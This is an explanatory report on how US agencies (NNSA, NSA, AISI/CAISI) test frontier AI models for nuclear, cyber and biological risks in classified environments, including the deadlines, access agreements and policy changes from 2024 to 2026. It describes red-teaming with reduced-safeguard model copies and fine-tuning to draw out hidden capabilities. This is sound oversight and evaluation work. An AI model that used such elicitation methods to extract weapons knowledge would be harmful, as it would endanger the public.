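# Testing and Using Frontier AI Models in Classified Settings in the United States, 2024 to 2025

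## What it means to test an AI model in a classified setting

Testing an AI model in a classified setting means running it on a computer system that the US government has approved to hold secrets, and having people with security clearances question it there. The models tested are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models near the best performance available at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Private companies build these models for the public market, outside the secure systems where the experts who can judge their answers work. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, began questioning Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse it to develop weapons. Its developer, Anthropic, believes that no frontier model had run in a Top Secret environment before, according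 to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

### Secrecy levels, clearances and need-to-know

The US government classifies ordinary secrets by the harm a leak would do. President Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009), sets three levels. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

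Information is classified at these levels only if an official with classification authority decides to classify it and can identify or describe the damage its disclosure could cause. The information must belong to the government or be under its control, and it must concern a subject on the order's list, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction. Where there is significant doubt, officials must leave the information unclassified. Under the order, facts that are harmless individually can also be classified as a collection if together they reveal a connection that they don't reveal separately. That rule was written for documents, but it fits language models rather well because much of what they do is combine scattered material.

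A clearance is a formal finding that the government may trust a person with secrets up to a given level. To see particular information at that level, the person must also show a "need to know" it, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Energy Department issues its own clearances, and a holder of its "Q" clearance is likely to get access to nuclear information, according to the department's *Overview of RD and FRD* (2010). This makes AI tests harder to staff. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who knows how to get answers out of a model may have no need to know how a warhead works, and a weapons physicist may never have used a chatbot for serious work.

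### Restricted Data

Nuclear secrets are covered by a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, whose main category is Restricted Data (RD). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines RD as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has since declassified or moved to another category. The RD label is added to a classification level, so a document can be Secret//RD or Top Secret//RD, according to *Classification* (2020), a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook.

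Nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers call nuclear weapons information "born secret". New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the Energy Department's Director of Classification rules on it. The Director asks, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help a hostile state or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains, the Director cannot classify it.

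Under the same regulation, the Director starts by presuming that basic physics, generic weapons effects, and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are open. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the details of critical production steps are presumed secret. A model that explains fission is therefore giving textbook information, but a model that correctly details a critical production step has produced something the department would presume to be Restricted Data. The boundary that matters to a tester lies between these two cases, and the detailed guides that mark it are often classified themselves.

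It is not fully settled whether "born secret" applies to a private company's chatbot. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it probably does. They rely on a 1979 case about a magazine, *The Progressive*, that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and assembled the article from public information. The government argued that the danger lay in bringing the concepts together for the first time, and a judge issued a preliminary injunction blocking publication. By analogy, a model that assembles a bomb design from public sources would be communicating Restricted Data, and a model with openly downloadable weights might itself be a secret if users could retrieve the design from it.

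There are two reasons for caution here. First, the injunction came from a single trial court and, as Zhang and Henderson note, binds no other court. The government also dropped the case later that year, after others had published similar material. Second, the regulation allows the Energy Department to classify privately generated information only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides to in writing. They cannot delegate that decision, and the department must then announce it in the Federal Register. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the idea that such information is secret without any official act. Government testers can mostly ignore the dispute, because anyone with access to Restricted Data must send material that might contain it to a trained classifier. Transcripts from testing a model on nuclear topics therefore go to review however a court would rule on the chatbot.

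### Why some tests need secrets

Most evaluations of AI models, which are structured tests with a defined way of scoring, need no secrecy. A tester can check whether a model writes working code by running the code. An answer about a nuclear weapon cannot be checked this way. The people who can tell whether it is right learned the subject inside the weapons programme and hold clearances for that reason. If they write down the correct answers so that others can score the test, the list is classified too. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives the sensitivity of this information as the company's reason for going to NNSA, because it makes the risk "challenging for a private company acting alone" to evaluate.

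The expert cannot help informally either. The federal regulation bars anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because a comment would show outsiders which published claims are true. A chatbot's answer in a private test is not quite open literature, but the same reasoning applies. A physicist who told a company that the model got the fourth step right and the fifth wrong would disclose the secret, even if the model had only guessed.

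Test questions can be as sensitive as the answers. A long set of questions, each harmless alone, may reveal which problems weapons designers find hard, and the rule in Executive Order 13526 covers such collections. Some tests also start from classified intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do. Only someone whom an agency has trained and appointed for the task may judge whether a document contains Restricted Data, so a test that produces thousands of model answers requires time from these reviewers as well as from physicists.

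Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, doubts the value of a filter that Anthropic built with NNSA's help. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is moot if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. The same doubt applies to the testing. The strongest reply is historical. Morland had no classified documents, and in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public information, after which the government classified his work. So the absence of secrets from the training data does not settle the matter. Khlaaf's objection is strong against a model that only repeats what it has read, but weaker against one that reasons about physics as well as a capable student. Much of the purpose of testing is to find out which kind of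 model one has.

### Testing for dangers, testing for suitability, and use

Three activities take place in classified environments, and they are easy to confuse because they share models, cloud providers and sometimes staff.

To test for dangers to the public, testers pose as malicious users and try to get harmful help from the model, which is called red-teaming. They often prefer a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some or all refusals and filters removed, because a refusal can hide information the model could provide. Developers frequently supply such copies, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NNSA did this kind of testing on Claude. A bad result is a reason for the developer to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release.

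Testing for suitability assumes an honest official and checks whether the model works reliably under the conditions of the official's job, keeps the official's data from leaking, and will remain available. A bad result is a reason not to buy the model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June 2026, calls this assurance. It requires systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

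Government use is the third activity, and it produces no test result. In November 2024 Anthropic, the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services launched a partnership to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Axios reported that deal and the NNSA tests in the same article. Anthropic disclosed the tests about a week after the deal, though they had been running since April. Both involved Claude models and Amazon Web Services, but only the NNSA work tested whether a model was dangerous.

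The same behaviour can be a good result in one test and a bad result in another. If Claude refuses to discuss the design of a warhead, a tester checking for dangerous capabilities is reassured, but a weapons laboratory that had hoped to use it for that work has found a defect. Anyone judging whether an agency has carried out a testing programme should therefore ask who would have acted on a bad result, and how. The number of users on a classified network shows that a model is being used, not that it has been tested. Security approval for a model to run at the Secret level shows that the hosting system meets the rules for protecting information, but doesn't show what the model knows about weapons.

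In NSPM-11, the White House treats adoption and assurance as separate pillars but says little about dangers to the public. The memorandum is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs most of the testing for those dangers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. That seems a fair description of the memorandum's emphasis, although its assurance requirements are detailed and have deadlines.

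### Who does the work

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is AI companies' main government contact for testing, and it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were not yet public.

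NNSA leads testing for nuclear risks. It draws on the Energy Department's national laboratories, which contractors run for the government. Two of them, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design nuclear weapons and have much of the country's expertise needed to judge whether an answer about a weapon is correct.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its AI Security Center works on threats to and from AI. Under President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, the center was to work with AISI on rapid classified testing of what models can do in cyber attacks, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

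The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, created in 2022, brings AI into the armed forces. It mostly deals with whether AI systems are suitable and how they are used.

### From October 2023 to late 2026

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which calls for a national security memorandum on AI.
- **April 2024:** NNSA starts to red-team Claude 3 Sonnet.
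- **August 2024:** Anthropic and OpenAI agree to let AISI test their models before release.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden issues NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
- **November 2024:** AISI sets up the TRAINS Taskforce, and Claude goes on offer to intelligence agencies.
- **January 2025:** President Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110, while NSM-25 stays in force.
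- **June 2025:** AISI becomes CAISI.
- **July 2025:** Trump releases his AI Action Plan.
- **August 2025:** Anthropic announces the nuclear classifier, an AI system that sorts harmful from benign conversations, which it built with NNSA.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs an order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports.
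- **5 June 2026:** NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces NSM-25.
- **3 September and 3 October 2026:** NSPM-11's 90-day and 120-day deadlines fall due, the later one covering standard test methods for AI in national security.

A testing programme passes through these steps in order:

1. The White House assigns the testing to agencies.
2. The agencies get access to models, if possible before release.
3. Engineers move a model into a classified environment.
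4. Cleared experts test it, for nuclear risks and then for cyber, biological and chemical ones.
5. The testers report results that they cannot publish.
6. Agencies put models to work on classified networks, and argue with developers over the permitted uses.
7. Officials keep the programme going when the presidency changes.

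## How the 2024 national security memorandum divided the testing

When President Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, NNSA had been red-teaming Claude for six months, and AISI had held agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since August. Section 3.3 of the memorandum divided future testing among agencies. AISI would continue to deal with the companies and would do the unclassified testing. Agencies that already worked with the relevant secrets would do the classified testing: the NSA for cyber attacks, and the Energy Department, mainly through NNSA, for nuclear and radiological risks. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) For chemical and biological weapons, the White House asked three agencies for a plan.

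### AISI and the unclassified tests

AISI was to be the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. It also had to build a lasting capability to lead the unclassified tests before release. These covered cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and how far a model can act on its own, but not nuclear risk. Where appropriate, AISI was also to examine civil rights risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination.

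The first dated task required AISI, by 22 April 2025, to "pursue" preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". AISI would have met this duty even if it had asked every company and all had refused. Any tests had to assess whether a model could help with cyber attacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. AISI then had to give feedback to the developer, the president's national security adviser and, as appropriate, other agencies.

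If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI was also to be the government's main channel for telling the developer and recommending a fix.

Subsection 3.3(d) limits AISI's role. Agencies may run their own tests on models they are considering buying. The agency that wants to use a model, not AISI, is responsible for judging whether it suits national security use.

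CSIS reported that a senior Biden administration official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for AISI. The next president could withdraw it because AISI had no basis in statute. AISI's successor, CAISI, still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

### The NSA and classified cyber tests

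The NSA, working through its AI Security Center and in coordination with AISI, had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to develop rapid, systematic classified testing of what models can do in cyber attacks. The tests had to measure how far a misused model could speed up offensive operations.

AISI was also testing for cyber risk, so a model could face two sets of cyber tests. The White House did not explain what the classified set would add. Presumably it would draw on the NSA's knowledge of which techniques work against well-defended networks and which software flaws are still secret, whereas AISI can score a model on public hacking exercises. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, wrote in Just Security that the NSA's task was among the memorandum's valuable requirements.

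The memorandum's public text requires the NSA only to have the capability to test models. It sets no date for testing a first model and requires no annual report on test results. The NSA had to submit only a general account of its activities, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon would append to their own reports. In March 2025, the NSA could have had a finished test suite, tested no models, and still been in compliance.

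### NNSA and nuclear risk

The Energy Department got the most detailed instructions. It also had until 21 February 2025, though the wording is softer: it "shall seek to" develop the capability, where the NSA simply "shall". The White House listed what the capability had to include:

- infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and classified information about threats
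- automated evaluations, which the department would update regularly
- an interface through which human experts could red-team a model
- legal and technical means of moving models into the facilities quickly and securely

Automated evaluations let testers easily compare one model with the next, but the results cover only the questions someone thought to include. In human red-teaming, an expert such as a physicist can go beyond those questions by following up on a partly correct answer, though she can't repeat the session for every new version.

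The last item on the list covers government models, proprietary models and open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. An open-weight model needs no contract, only a safe route into the classified environment. For a proprietary model, the department also needs the company's agreement on who may hold the weights and what happens to them afterwards. The memorandum calls for legal as well as technical tools because legal problems can delay a test as easily as technical ones.

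**The 30-day evaluation.** By 22 April 2025 the department had to use this capability to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after NNSA received it "at an appropriate classification level". To have the full 30 days, NNSA would have needed the model by 23 March, 30 days after the deadline for having the capability.

The starting point of the 30 days matters more than their length. They begin when NNSA has the model in a form it can test at the right secrecy level, so months of negotiation, copying and security approval don't count. NNSA could meet the limit every time and still be testing models that the public had been using for a year. Judging the programme therefore requires three dates for each model: when the public got it, when NNSA got it, and when the evaluation ended. It is also unclear whether the limit applied to one model or to every model. A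 department short of staff could have read the phrase "a frontier AI model" as requiring a single demonstration.

The evaluations had to cover models without significant modifications and, as appropriate, models that testers had fine-tuned or changed in other ways that could improve performance. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Testing the unmodified model shows roughly what an ordinary user can get from it. Testing the fine-tuned model shows something closer to what a capable group could get if it had the weights, and gives some warning of what the next generation of models might do without such changes.

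If testers find no dangerous knowledge in the unmodified model, that is weak evidence of safety, since refusals may be hiding what the model knows. An alarming result after fine-tuning may come from the added examples, especially if the testers took them from classified material, and they would then have to separate what the model worked out from what they had taught it. A model that has learned from Restricted Data also has to stay inside the classified environment, so testers can't return that copy to the company for repair.

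By 21 July 2025, and every year after, the department had to send the president a summary of each evaluation, a recommendation on whether corrective action was necessary, and a statement on whether the test methods were good enough. The recommendation had to cover any steps needed to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The memorandum evidently allowed for the possibility that a commercial model might produce nuclear secrets, but it did not specify what the government would do to the model's owner.

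### Chemical and biological risk

The memorandum divided classified testing of AI models for chemical and biological weapons risks among several agencies. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI had until 22 May 2025 to write a roadmap for this testing, in consultation with the Pentagon and others. Homeland Security was to supply information on threats, advise on whether proposed tests were feasible, and help interpret the results. The Energy Department was to set up a pilot project by 21 July 2025 with the staff and facilities for classified tests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) shows that these were duties to plan and prepare, and that none of them set a date for a classified test of a model.

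Informed readers of the memorandum reached different conclusions about who was in charge. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes Homeland Security as responsible, in coordination with other agencies. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes the department's own job as coordinating chemical and biological assessments across the government. Neither reading is unreasonable, which suggests that the memorandum did not assign the work clearly.

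One reason to go slowly was that the tests could be mistaken for offensive weapons development, and the roadmap had to include safeguards against this. The United States has signed treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and a secret government project that pushes a model to design a pathogen could look like a breach to other countries. The NSA and NNSA have less of this problem because the United States openly maintains cyber forces and nuclear weapons.

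### Sharing results

Every agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems had to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing the tests. This included tests that an agency paid a contractor to run.

The 30-day rule for sharing findings with AISI had an exception for classified information that could defeat its purpose, because AISI is part of a civilian standards agency. Unless AISI had staff with the right clearances and a need to know, NNSA could send it little more than an overall conclusion. AISI would then have to persuade a developer to change a model without being able to explain why. The 30-day limit also did not apply to AISI's own findings, which it had to share with other agencies only "as appropriate".

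NNSA could take 30 days to evaluate a model and another 30 to report, so AISI might not hear about a problem until two months after the handover. If the company released the model in the meantime, the warning would come after deployment, even though no agency had missed a deadline.

### Duties, owners and deadlines

| Duty | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Develop rapid classified tests of models' use in cyber attacks | NSA, with AISI | 21 February 2025 (120 days) |
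| Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risk | Energy Department through NNSA, with AISI and NSA | 21 February 2025 (120 days) |
| Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release | AISI | 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
| Issue guidance to developers on testing and managing risks | AISI | 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
| Develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities, such as science and coding | AISI, consulting other agencies | 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
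| Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | Energy Department through NNSA | 22 April 2025 (180 days) |
| Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI | 22 May 2025 (210 days) |
| Set up a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy Department | 21 July 2025 (270 days) |
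| Send the president a first annual report on safety assessments | AISI | 21 July 2025 (270 days) |
| Send the president a first annual assessment of nuclear and radiological evaluations | Energy Department | 21 July 2025 (270 days) |
| Share test results with AISI | Every agency that conducts or funds safety tests | 30 days after each test ends |

Every deadline in the table fell under President Trump, the earliest a month after his inauguration. NSM-25 remained in force until he rescinded it in June 2026. The table may be incomplete because the memorandum has a classified annex, which covers adversaries' use of AI among other topics.

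### The TRAINS Taskforce

Section 3.3 directed agencies several times to coordinate with AISI but did not create a forum for doing so. NSM-25 did create the AI National Security Coordination Group, but that group dealt mainly with the government's own use of AI. Commerce was not among its eleven named members, though it may have been able to join later.

AISI filled the gap on 20 November 2024 by setting up the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its 17 national laboratories; Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to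 develop new evaluation methods together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The taskforce also covered subjects outside section 3.3, including conventional military capabilities.

The laboratories sent other specialists as well as weapons scientists. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State chose Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led its work on generative AI (PNNL, 2024). That seems sensible for a group whose shared problem was method, because how people question a model affects the result as much as what they know about weapons.

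AISI announced the taskforce two weeks after the presidential election. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about AISI's future, since the incoming president planned to repeal the order behind the institute. NIST announced no budget for the taskforce and no power to settle disputes among its members. AISI, a small civilian office, chaired the group, which included the NSA, and could only persuade the other members.

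TRAINS survived nonetheless, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, though NIST did not name the newcomers. Government evaluators from outside Commerce may now take part in CAISI's evaluations, and NIST describes the taskforce as the channel through which they regularly give feedback. This is the best public evidence that the separate parts of the testing are connected, but it doesn't show whether classified findings also pass through the taskforce.

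### One testing body or several

One reason to split the testing among agencies is that some already hold the relevant secrets. NNSA can judge an answer about a warhead because its laboratories design warheads. Moving that judgement to a new agency would require more clearances and secure rooms, and let more people know how weapons work, to duplicate an ability that already exists. The same is true of the NSA and unpublished software flaws. Separate testers also give some protection against error, since a mistake in one agency's method needn't spread to the others.

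One argument for having a single body do all the testing is that getting the best performance out of a frontier model takes much the same skill whether the subject is uranium or malware. Few people in government have that skill, and splitting them among AISI, the NSA and NNSA leaves each with a small team. A company would also rather negotiate with one agency than with three, and each additional copy of its model's weights has to be guarded.

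Which side is right depends on whether subject experts or people who know how to test models are scarcer. For nuclear weapons, subject experts are plainly scarcer, because the law limits who may learn the subject. The answer is less clear for cyber, since much of the relevant skill is outside government. NSM-25 was a reasonable compromise on paper, giving companies a single point of contact, AISI, while keeping classified testing separate. AISI was the weak part. *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists eight deliverables that fell wholly or partly to AISI, which lacked significant funding and staff. CSET analyst Colin Shea-Blymyer also found the roles of AISI and the "expert agencies" unclear, and warned that vendors whose products an agency had dropped might bring their complaints to AISI.

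President Trump has since moved cyber testing towards a single decision-maker, the NSA's director. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", which developers may offer to the government before release. NIST, AISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

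Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the technical knowledge can catch its errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. She accepts that another step would take time and money, and time may be the harder to find because the government has only 30 days to look at a model. Her objection applies to any body that both sets a standard and decides which models meet it, and would include a single civilian institute with all of AISI's and the NSA's duties.

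### How gaps between agencies show

Each agency reports on its own share of the testing, so a gap seldom shows in any one report. The simplest way to find gaps is to combine the reports in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each risk. Each cell lists who ran the test, at what classification level and when. An empty cell is a gap. If a cell lists two agencies and neither has seen the other's results, they may be duplicating work.

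Such a grid has an empty column if it is filled in from section 3.3 alone. AISI was to test how far models can act on their own, but no agency had the job of testing this in a classified environment. Some risks also don't clearly belong to one column. If a model helps someone hack the control system of a nuclear power plant, the NSA, NNSA and CISA could each reasonably expect another to have tested for it.

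Companies may notice problems with the division of testing before auditors do. For example, two agencies might ask for the same model under different terms, or one agency might tell a developer about a serious finding that the developer's official contact knows nothing about. Vague verbs in progress reports are another sign. If a report describes a capability as "established" but names no model, the agency may never have used the capability.

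In June 2026 some officials complained that the new order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. A month later the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear which organisations should do the technical work of building the benchmarks. CSET had similarly found AISI's role unclear in 2024.

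Outsiders can no longer tell much about how the testing is divided. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA has a key role in the programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies are taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

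## Getting access to unreleased models

An agency can test a released model by buying access to it. An unreleased model runs only on computers that its developer controls, so the government needs either the developer's consent or a law requiring the developer to provide access. NNSA did not face this problem in its first classified tests because Anthropic had put Claude 3 Sonnet on sale in March 2024, a month before the testing began. But testers still need early access to models, because a developer can fix a danger far more easily before customers depend on the model.

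### The agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which recorded what the parties intended to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding. If a company had withheld a model, AISI probably could not have taken it to court.

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after their public release. AISI and the companies would also research how to measure the models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

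NIST left several things open in the announcement that a tester would want to know:

- which models count as "major", and whether an update to an existing model does
- how many days before release the access begins
- whether testers get the public version, a reduced-safeguard version or the weights
- whether testers may use a classified environment
- what happens if the testers find something serious and the company disagrees

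Some of this vagueness probably helped, because companies sign loose agreements more readily than strict ones, and a fixed number of days might have become outdated as developers released models more often. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether a company has complied. OpenAI would have met the terms that NIST announced even if it had handed over a model only two days before release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

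### Renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. When CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, NIST said the earlier partnerships now reflected the Commerce Secretary's directions to CAISI and the AI Action Plan. It did not say which terms had changed. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* connects the new agreements to a July 2025 pledge to work with companies on vetting models for national security risks, and to officials' alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

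The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, which the 2024 announcement did not mention, but NIST did not say that any of the three companies had moved a model into such an environment. It is a little unclear whether the clause covers the renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, though it would be odd to leave out the two companies that had worked with AISI longest.

Microsoft told Reuters that it and government scientists would build shared datasets and workflows for testing its models and would probe for unexpected behaviour. Of the other two new signatories, Google declined to comment and xAI did not immediately respond.

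Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US frontier laboratory now took part in testing before release, but that depends on whether Meta counts as major. Meta was not among the five companies, although the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* lists it as a US developer of frontier models. In the 20 months between the two announcements, Google and xAI released frontier models without any announced agreement with the institute.

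CAISI's 40 or more evaluations are decent evidence that developers give it models to test. But NIST did not say how many of those models were unreleased, and the agreements also cover testing after release. To judge whether early access works, a reader would need to know how many models CAISI received before release and how many days before.

### What testers may receive

"Access" can mean several things, and a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which of them the testers had.

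With interface access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and testers send it questions and read its answers. If they use the public version, a dangerous answer is good evidence that the model is dangerous, but a refusal proves little.

Interface access is a problem for classified work because the testers' questions go to the company. An NNSA physicist can't type Restricted Data into a chatbot that a private company hosts on ordinary servers, so testers are limited to unclassified questions unless someone installs the model inside a classified environment. A developer that keeps logs can still learn from unclassified questions what worries the government, and could train the next version on the test.

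Developers can give testers a version with reduced safeguards in two ways. The easier way is to switch off the filters outside the model that check questions and answers, but the model may still refuse because it was trained to. The other way is to supply a copy that never had refusal training, or that the developer has trained to comply. If testers get a copy with only the filters off and it refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, they still don't know what it could have explained.

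Testers learn more with both the normal version of a model and one with reduced safeguards than with either alone. The reduced version shows what the model can do, and comparing the two shows how much the safeguards block. This helps the developer decide what to fix. Weak safeguards can be strengthened in days or weeks, but if the concern is that the model knows too much, the developer may have to retrain it or restrict who can use it.

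**Fine-tuning through the developer.** Testers can fine-tune a model without holding its weights by sending examples to the developer, which trains a copy of the model on them. This does not work with classified examples, because the developer would have to receive them.

**Weights.** Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own computers, so the developer doesn't see their questions. They can repeat a test exactly, examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers, and fine-tune it on classified material, which requires having the weights. This is the only form of access that shows directly what a thief could do with the weights.

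Companies have good reasons to hesitate to share a model's weights, because the weights are their most valuable property and every copy could be stolen. The government also needs enough specialised chips, and engineers who can make the model run as well as it does at the company. A model is usually sold with software that lets it search, run code and work through long tasks. If testers have the weights but a poorer version of that software, they will underestimate what the model can do. As a compromise, a cloud provider can host the weights in a classified environment and give cleared testers only an interface. This keeps the testers' questions secret from the outside world, but they cannot change the model themselves.

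Developers can also supply documents, including their own test results, a description of the training data, and their release plans. Testers can use these to decide where to look first and to identify risks the company did not examine, but they can't confirm the company's findings without the model. The documents are most useful for checking the other forms of access, for example whether the copy supplied is the one the company describes.

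Besides setting the date, an access agreement for classified testing should identify the exact model version, list which safeguards are on, include the tools customers will get, state who may see the questions and answers, and say what happens to the copy after the test. If a programme's records lack these details for a given model, a finding of "no serious risk" means very little.

### The reporting duty of 2023 and the Energy Department bill

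The government can compel a developer to report what it is doing, hand over a model, or wait for permission to release it. In October 2023, President Biden used the power to compel reporting.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their own red-teaming results. Until Commerce set a different threshold, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

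Companies did not have to give anyone the model. The government would have read a company's account of its red-teaming without being able to repeat the tests, which is documents-only access in the terms above. Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The August 2024 agreements offered more, because AISI would get the models themselves, but they had less legal force.

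In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making access mandatory. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme at the Energy Department, including classified testing, and require every developer of an advanced system to take part. Developers would have to provide their code, training data and weights on request. Those that deployed a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

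Under the bill as introduced, a developer must participate before releasing a model. A developer that handed over everything and got an alarming result could still release the model, although the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill is therefore less strict than its fines make it seem. The department is well suited to nuclear testing but less suited to cyber testing, which is the NSA's subject. Congress had not passed the bill by late November 2026, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

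### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register on 5 June as Executive Order 14409, set a deadline of 1 August for the classified cyber benchmarks and for the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same date, the agencies had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered, give the government access to one that is, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

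The access period is "up to 30 days", so a company that offers five days is within the terms. The period comes before the model goes to trusted partners, who get it before the public. A company could give the government a month, then give partners a month, then release the model generally, or it could complete all three steps within a week.

The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but unusually good at explaining bomb design would not be a covered frontier model, and the Energy Department is not among the agencies section 3 names. Early access for nuclear, chemical and biological testing therefore still depends on CAISI's agreements and on whatever NNSA arranges directly with companies. In May, Tom's Hardware wrote that it was unclear how CAISI's agreements would fit with the review the White House was then considering. The order did not resolve this, so a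 developer could face two requests for the same model.

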